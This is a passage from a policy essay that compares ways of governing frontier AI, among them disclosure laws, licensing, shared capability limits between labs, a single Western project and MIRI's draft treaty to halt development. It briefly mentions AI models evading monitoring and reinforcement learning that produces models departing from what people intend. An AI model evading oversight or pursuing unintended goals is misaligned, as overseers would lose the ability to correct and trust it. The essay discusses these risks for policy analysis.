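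The measure is also easier to reverse than a decision to keep weights private. Anyone who downloads the model can train it further, and much writing about hacking is public. Retraining takes some skill and money, so the removal probably stops careless misuse better than it stops a government or a serious gang. It also hinders defenders, who use the same skills to find flaws in their own systems. Still, Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up performance that it could have advertised. Its choice shows that an independent developer may limit a dangerous ability, but it does not bind Z.ai or anyone else, and under the unilateralist's curse the least worried developer can still release that ability.

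### Cryptography

Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and software updates, and it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. By early December 2026 the NSA had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

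Their position resembles Szilard's. Banks and phone makers won't replace an encryption method unless someone convinces them that it is weak, and a convincing explanation may help attackers. But people can replace a broken encryption method, whereas nobody in Szilard's imaginary world could have removed all the glass and metal. A company can also announce that a method is unsafe and keep the details of the attack private for a while.

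Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, replied in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. In the calculation above, she would set *r* high. Raschka's measurements put open-weight models only months behind, and other researchers may find the same weaknesses without stealing anything.

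Repairs are also slow, because replacing an encryption method means changing standards, software and equipment worldwide, which usually takes years. A six-month head start would therefore cover only a small part of the work, as in the last row of the table. Some of the harm is also irreversible, because a spy who records encrypted messages today can read them whenever someone breaks the method. Both facts are reasons to begin replacing weak methods at once, and that requires many cryptographers to know which ones are weak.

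The NSA's request is reasonable where it covers the working details of an attack, which few people need. A pause on research is much harder to defend. Cryptographers test whether a replacement is safe by trying to break it, so a pause would also delay the repair. The agency also has mixed motives. It both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that only it knows about. There is no public evidence that this explains the request, but anyone who applies the constrained vision consistently would want the decision to involve a body with no interest in keeping the weakness secret.

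### Dangers that nobody can repair

If Nielsen is right that some recipes for ruin would defeat any defence, *D* has no limit for those dangers, and giving defenders a head start would not help. The only protection would be to keep the ability from everyone who might misuse it, and that would last only as long as the restriction held. The delay might still be useful if people used it to find a defence they had thought impossible, or to build institutions they trusted to enforce a longer ban.

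It is uncertain how much time there would be to respond to a dangerous technology. Nielsen draws some hope from what he calls governance feedback loops, in which a worse threat produces a stronger response. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for example, but that damage built up over years and scientists could measure it. Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how anyone could use last week's laboratory result to cause mass destruction, which might leave only hours or days to respond. He also notes that decades of effort achieved only limited nuclear disarmament, although everyone could see the danger. Waiting for a disaster before restricting anything is defensible only if the early disasters will be survivable, and nobody currently knows whether that is true of AI.

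Whether a restriction can hold depends mostly on whether it applies to something physical. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and partly because the materials are hard to make. Advanced chips are also scarce and hard to make, so governments can realistically limit who trains the next frontier model, at least if the United States and China both want to. They have much less chance of controlling weights that people have already copied.

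Biology may be more favourable than software in this respect, because a person with dangerous instructions still needs DNA, equipment and somewhere to work. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the order and the customer, and these checks keep working after a model has leaked. They are a form of non-proliferation, because they deny some people materials, but they also provide what Narayanan and Kapoor want from resilience, since they do not depend on controlling the AI. A hacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, so there is no equivalent supplier that could run such checks.

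## Arrangements between an open market and a single authority

Checks on DNA orders bind every manufacturer but leave each free to run its own business. Most proposals for governing AI likewise restrict one kind of decision and leave the rest to competitors. Here they are, roughly in order of how much they centralise:

| Arrangement | Who makes the restricted decision | What competitors still decide |
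|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audit laws | Legislators, about what developers must reveal | What to build, when to release it, how much risk to accept |
| Court-ordered blocking | A judge, if the government brings a case | Everything the judge has not blocked |
| Licensing | An agency, before each release or training run | Which projects to propose |
| Limits agreed among laboratories | The laboratories jointly | Everything below the limit |
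| Public ownership | Depends on the votes that come with the shares | Anything from everything to nothing |
| A single project | Its managers and the governments behind it | At most, how to adapt and sell its models |
| A treaty to halt development | The governments that run the treaty | How to use existing models and build small ones |

Each arrangement can be judged by whether people can find and correct its mistakes, whether it relieves the pressure to race, and what a dishonest or frightened person could do with the power it creates.

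### What companies must reveal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must report incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation of the act can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028.

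These laws mainly govern what companies disclose, so a company that publishes a lax safety policy and follows it has largely complied. The fines are also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 0.2% of it to a $1 million fine, and bad publicity probably matters more.

The disclosure laws help laboratories and legislators learn. One laboratory's incident report can warn the others, and legislators can see whether a 72-hour reporting deadline produces better reports than a 15-day one. The laws do less to restrain races between companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder, so disclosure helps most when it covers AI models that companies have not yet released. The laws are hard to abuse, because officials gain information but no veto. They are weakest where a company chooses and pays its own auditor, because the auditor then has a reason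 to be lenient, as the agencies that rated mortgage bonds before 2008 did.

The federal government has a voluntary counterpart to the Illinois law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. A binding accord would look much like the Illinois law.

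### Licences and court orders

A licensing system bars a developer from proceeding until an agency agrees, whereas a system of court orders lets it proceed unless the government persuades a judge to stop it. Anthropic circulated a bill of the second kind in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The companies' evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that the company admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

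The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, attacks the bill's thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. He says they would allow a model to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, since liability and criminal law would still apply below the thresholds. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk.

The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. Suppose developers produce 100 models, two of which are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so a flagged model has about a 16% chance of being dangerous. An agency that refused a licence to every flagged model would stop about 90% of the dangerous ones, but five of every six it refused would be safe. A judge who had to find that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous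 would stop none of the flagged models on this evidence. The burden of proof therefore decides the outcome for every flagged model in advance. The judge's rule is better if people can undo the harm, and the agency's may be better if they can't.

Learning is easier with courts than with a licensing agency, because judges publish their reasons and companies can appeal, while an agency rarely finds out that it refused something harmless. Licensing does more to limit races, since every developer has to wait for the same approval, whereas a court order stops one model while its competitors carry on. But licensing is much easier to abuse. The airline regulators who admitted no new major carrier for forty years had the power to withhold approval, and the officials who reviewed models in the summer of 2026 had it informally. A statute could reduce the risk of abuse by publishing the criteria and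 treating an application as approved if the agency missed a deadline, though a deadline would also let through a dangerous model that officials had not finished testing.

### Limits agreed among laboratories

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that laboratories adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would loosen as safety methods improve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Laboratories would therefore still compete, but within the shared limits.

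Setting a ceiling on AI capability requires a way to measure it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, the pretraining loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and he published the company's figures even though they help its competitors.

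Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss measures only the first stage of training, pretraining. In the second, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

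Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with little sacrifice, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong. If the limit covered only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports from Anthropic's reply that laboratories could spend the time below the limit finding better ways to train.

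OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress between them. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. Laboratories also divide text into pieces differently, so their scores may not be comparable. Even so, a researcher at the evaluator METR thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power, because laboratories keep learning to do more with the same chips.

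Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to reduce to a number, so somebody would have to judge whether a model had exceeded the limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the computing that companies spend on making models more capable. They note that counting all of a company's work would be simplest and hardest to cheat, but they propose a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to spend the rest of their computing on safety and lets outsiders access the models. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work.

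Agreed limits address the race more directly than the other arrangements that leave companies independent, because each laboratory could slow down knowing that its main rivals had done the same. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a checker, a laboratory that suspected its rivals of cheating would start racing again. A limit that only American companies observed might slow frontier development for only a few months, until Moonshot caught up.

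The agreement could also become a cartel. Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing on how good their products may be, and the firms writing the limits would gain the most from holding newcomers back. A government could exempt such an agreement on condition that its terms were public and any developer could join. It would also need to apply the limit to the leading firms' unreleased models. Otherwise those firms could agree not to sell stronger models but still use them internally.

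### Owning shares and directing research

A share gives its owner a claim on profits and usually a vote, but these don't by themselves let the owner decide what researchers work on. OpenAI's reported offer to the US government of 5% of the company would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to a report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). A 5% shareholder cannot choose a research programme. Senator Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each big AI company could give it that power, if the shares carried ordinary votes. Half the equity might not be enough under Anthropic's structure, because the founders' special share would outvote the government on most questions. Conversely, a "golden share" can carry a veto with almost no claim on profits.

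Owning shares in a company affects a government's motives even if it never votes them, because officials are then regulating the government's own investment. At the valuation behind OpenAI's offer, half the company would be worth $426 billion. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Treasury about $43 billion, compared with $4 billion if it owned 5%. Techdirt raises a cruder worry, that a company may hand over shares to avoid attack by the president, and asks how the public would get the money or avoid the losses.

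Opponents of common ownership tend to miss one advantage, which is that an owner with equal stakes in every laboratory gains little when one beats another. Its enmity in the race model is close to zero, and it could tell managers not to cut corners for the sake of winning. But it would have to use its votes to do so, which brings back political direction, and it would have no shares in Chinese laboratories.

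Ackerman wants full nationalisation. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, and argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building "an extinction machine" or exaggerating its power to sell shares. That is a strong reason to give an outsider access to the companies, but a weaker reason for state ownership, because an auditor could find out the same facts and a nationalised laboratory could not have refused the Pentagon as Anthropic did. Konwinski, who is equally uneasy about a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier, would rather have a research commons with enough public money to compete with them. Unlike nationalisation, this would increase the number of independent developers.

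### A single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their AGI efforts. Western companies would stop racing one another, although teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could achieve some of this without a merger. A merger would also end useful kinds of competition, since rivals look for flaws in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

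The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the chips might speed up the Western project and lengthen its lead, which would give it more time to pause and test at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories. If pooling brought Western AGI forward by six months and the response brought Chinese AGI forward by eight, the lead would shrink by two months. Bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas could also slow the Western project, and a government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause.

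Security against theft could also be better or worse under a single project. It would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the government's best protection, but it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. Some weak points, such as employees and buildings, depend on the total size of the development effort rather than the number of projects.

Forethought is most confident in its argument about power. A single project would have no Western rival able to expose a secret loyalty, little reason to sell its best models, and closer ties to the government. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising is probably harmful, mainly for this reason, and warns against being very confident of the opposite. It would reconsider if, for example, only a single project could keep its models secure, or if the risk of AI takeover was much higher than it believes.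 It puts the risk from misalignment below 10%, and a reader who thinks the risk is 50% could accept every other step of the argument and still prefer one project.

Some people argue that projects will merge anyway as training becomes more expensive. Forethought answers that rising costs would reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can each take half the revenue and still make money.

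It also describes mixed designs. The single project would do only the expensive first stage of training and the safety tests, and would have to share models close to its best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would leave decisions about use with people who know what hospitals and farmers need. Alternatively, several projects could continue, but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. A rule could also require the leader to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. All of these designs require someone who can enforce them against a very powerful project. With separate companies, rivals who want to survive provide the restraint without anyone having to impose it deliberately.

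An international project would at least involve more than one government. Supporters often cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and one chapter in a Chatham House collection by Krasodomski, Jones and colleagues (2024) considers what a "CERN for AI" might do. CERN's member states share the costs and publish the results, which give no country much of a military or commercial advantage. That arrangement suits safety research better than building a powerful model. Intelsat, which Western governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, had a valuable product to control. Its members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American member began with about 61% of the total. Such terms can persuade a leading country to join, but they also leave most of the power with that country.

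In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) drafts a treaty for such a project in plain English. He tentatively thinks the idea is feasible and desirable, but expects the details to be "almost certainly off-base". His own organisation's doubts about a single Western project also apply to an international one, because several governments can share control of a monopoly without making it answerable to people who aren't represented in it.

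### A treaty to stop

The most restrictive proposals would stop everyone from building the largest AI systems, rather than choose who builds them. An early draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban AI systems above a set amount of computing. MIRI's draft, which its *Summary* (2026) explains article by article, goes further. Developers would need approval and monitoring to train a model with more than 10²² arithmetic operations, and training with more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. Further training of an existing model would become illegal at 10²³. These limits are low. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴, four times the 10²⁴ limit.

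The draft relies on controlling chips because software is much harder to find. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to move them to a monitored site. Running at about half their rated speed, 16 such chips would reach the monitoring threshold in roughly two weeks and the ban threshold in about four years. A small hidden cluster is therefore not much of a threat by itself, but many linked clusters would be, so the draft also restricts research into training across scattered machines.

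It also has to restrict other research, because better methods make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable each year. The restrictions would cover research on more efficient chips and on any training method that greatly increased general ability or reduced the computing it required. Medical diagnosis, industrial automation and other narrow uses would stay legal, and people could keep using today's models.

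An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous decision. A technical body would track chips from the factory, monitor how data centres use them and carry out inspections at short notice. Both countries would also spy on each other to check compliance, as they do under arms-control treaties. A state accused of cheating would have five days to respond. Penalties would begin with sanctions. As a last resort, states could use cyberattacks or military force against a site that was developing superintelligence.

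The Council could hardly rule against the United States or China, because its rulings must be unanimous and the accused would have a vote. The draft provides real enforcement against a small country, but between its two founders it depends, like most arms-control agreements, on each side's ability to notice cheating and resume the race. A withdrawing state would have to give a year's notice and let the others make sure that it could not pursue superintelligence. A great power that was leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate with that.

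In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) admit that the halt they propose would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course would. They judge the halt worthwhile because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. They think it might have to last for decades, and they insist that it must be worldwide. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

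A verified halt would do more than any other arrangement to end the race, because nobody could win it. By design, it would limit what people could learn about new models. Researchers could still learn about safety if they could make progress by studying systems weaker than the ones they worry about. The halt would also create a risk of abuse, because two governments would control most of the world's advanced chips, keep test results secret by default and have a treaty that authorised force. Someone who accepts MIRI's view of the danger may reasonably accept that risk, but someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten thousand has no reason to.

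Even with good intentions, verification would be hard. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges that it is difficult to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. The politics are also unpromising. On 2 October 2026, The Star ran the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that in November, after talks with President Xi, Trump said they had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. MIRI does not expect governments to sign its draft soon. It suggests beginning with secure communication between officials, notice of large training runs and joint trials of inspection methods. Burke would have had few objections to these first steps, since they would be useful even if a halt never followed and governments could drop them if they failed.

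### Several authorities, none supreme

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. Many economists had assumed that users would exhaust such a resource unless the state ran it or someone owned it. Ostrom found communities that had managed shared resources for centuries without state control or private ownership, as well as many that had failed. She is closely associated with polycentric governance, in which several authorities overlap and none has power over all the others.

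The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, by Alex Chalmers, reports that in the arrangements that lasted, the people who used the resource made the rules and bore the consequences. They learned how well the rules worked by watching one another as they fished or watered their fields. They had several ways of catching cheats, so one failure did not bring down the system. In eastern Spain, local associations share out the water within each canal. A tribunal above them has met outside Valencia Cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries to settle disputes between communities. It supplies rules that the associations need but does not distribute the water.

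Chalmers uses this to criticise people who want to replace large AI companies with federations of community-owned models. Somebody would have to pay for the computing, set technical standards, settle disputes over data and stop richer companies from absorbing the projects. Communities lack the money and legal authority to do this by voluntary agreement. It is also unclear who belongs to a "community" when its members live all over the world, or what would stop a few articulate activists from taking it over. Decentralisation therefore needs a framework in which someone can set boundaries and intervene when those boundaries fail.

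Chalmers would give most decisions about the use of AI to existing bodies. Oncologists, for example, would set norms for AI in cancer care because they learn what works by treating patients. A malpractice insurer could charge more to doctors who ignored those norms, and a hospital could refuse to buy tools that did not meet them. A developer would have to satisfy all of these bodies rather than win over one regulator. Bryson (2026), in *notes for un global dialogue on ai*, similarly warns that concentrating power makes it easier for companies to capture regulators, and thinks differences between regulators can be useful. Chalmers would still leave the security of model weights and the thresholds for dangerous abilities to states, acting alone or together.

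One of his readers found a weakness in the comparison. Fishermen want to catch fish but also want some left next year, whereas taxi drivers asked to judge a driverless car may call it unsafe because it threatens their jobs. Professional bodies have often kept out competitors in the name of safety, so the oncologists' norms also need a check.

Ostrom's conditions fit the use of AI much better than its development. A cancer doctor sees the results of a bad tool, but most victims of an engineered epidemic would have had no say in the model that helped cause it. Several authorities can also bring back the unilateralist's curse if any one of them can license the publication of a model's weights. Overlapping authorities work well when each controls only what happens in its own hospitals or courts, but badly when one authority's mistake spreads everywhere.

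They also can't do much about concentration at the frontier, as Chalmers admits. The Decentralization Research Center's findings from October 2026 are consistent with this. After 36 interviews and a survey of nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, it found alternatives to concentrated AI at every stage except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. A few large companies are also easiest to inspect at those two stages.

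### Whether a general rule is central control

Hayek distinguished general rules from central planning, though some defenders of free markets treat any binding rule on AI as a step towards it. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours as compatible with competition, provided that their benefits exceeded their costs. He objected to orders that told particular people what to do for a purpose the authority had chosen. Under a general rule, people know in advance what they may not do and can pursue their own purposes without asking permission. Sowell's test gives a similar answer, because individuals still make the decisions and the authority only maintains the framework.

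By this standard, neither SB 53 nor a law requiring every insurer to have a person review rejected claims is central control. A secret federal framework with a classified threshold is much closer to it, even if officials call it voluntary, because a developer cannot know what it requires without asking. Licensing falls in between. An agency has little discretion if it must approve any model that passes a published test, but a great deal if it may refuse any model it considers contrary to the public interest.

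A general rule can still be a bad one. A law that forbade everyone to publish software would be oppressive even though it treated all citizens alike. A law can also be general in form but aimed at a few companies, as any rule about frontier models must be while only a few companies build them. It is therefore important for legislators to base thresholds on the level of danger and to apply the rules to the government's own models. An army that exempted itself from the rules on AI weapons would be using those rules to disarm everyone else.

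MIRI's draft combines general rules with official discretion. Its ban on training above 10²⁴ operations is a general rule, and developers can calculate in advance whether they would break it. But a scientist could not know whether the draft's research restrictions covered a new method without asking the officials who interpret the phrase "significantly increase model capabilities". The same officials could lower the thresholds, authorise exceptions and pause a training run that alarmed them. In Hayek's sense, this is central control over one field of research. A follower of the constrained vision might still accept such control for a danger that nobody could survive, but would want to know who could end the control. The draft provides for a review every three years, and any fundamental change would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing.
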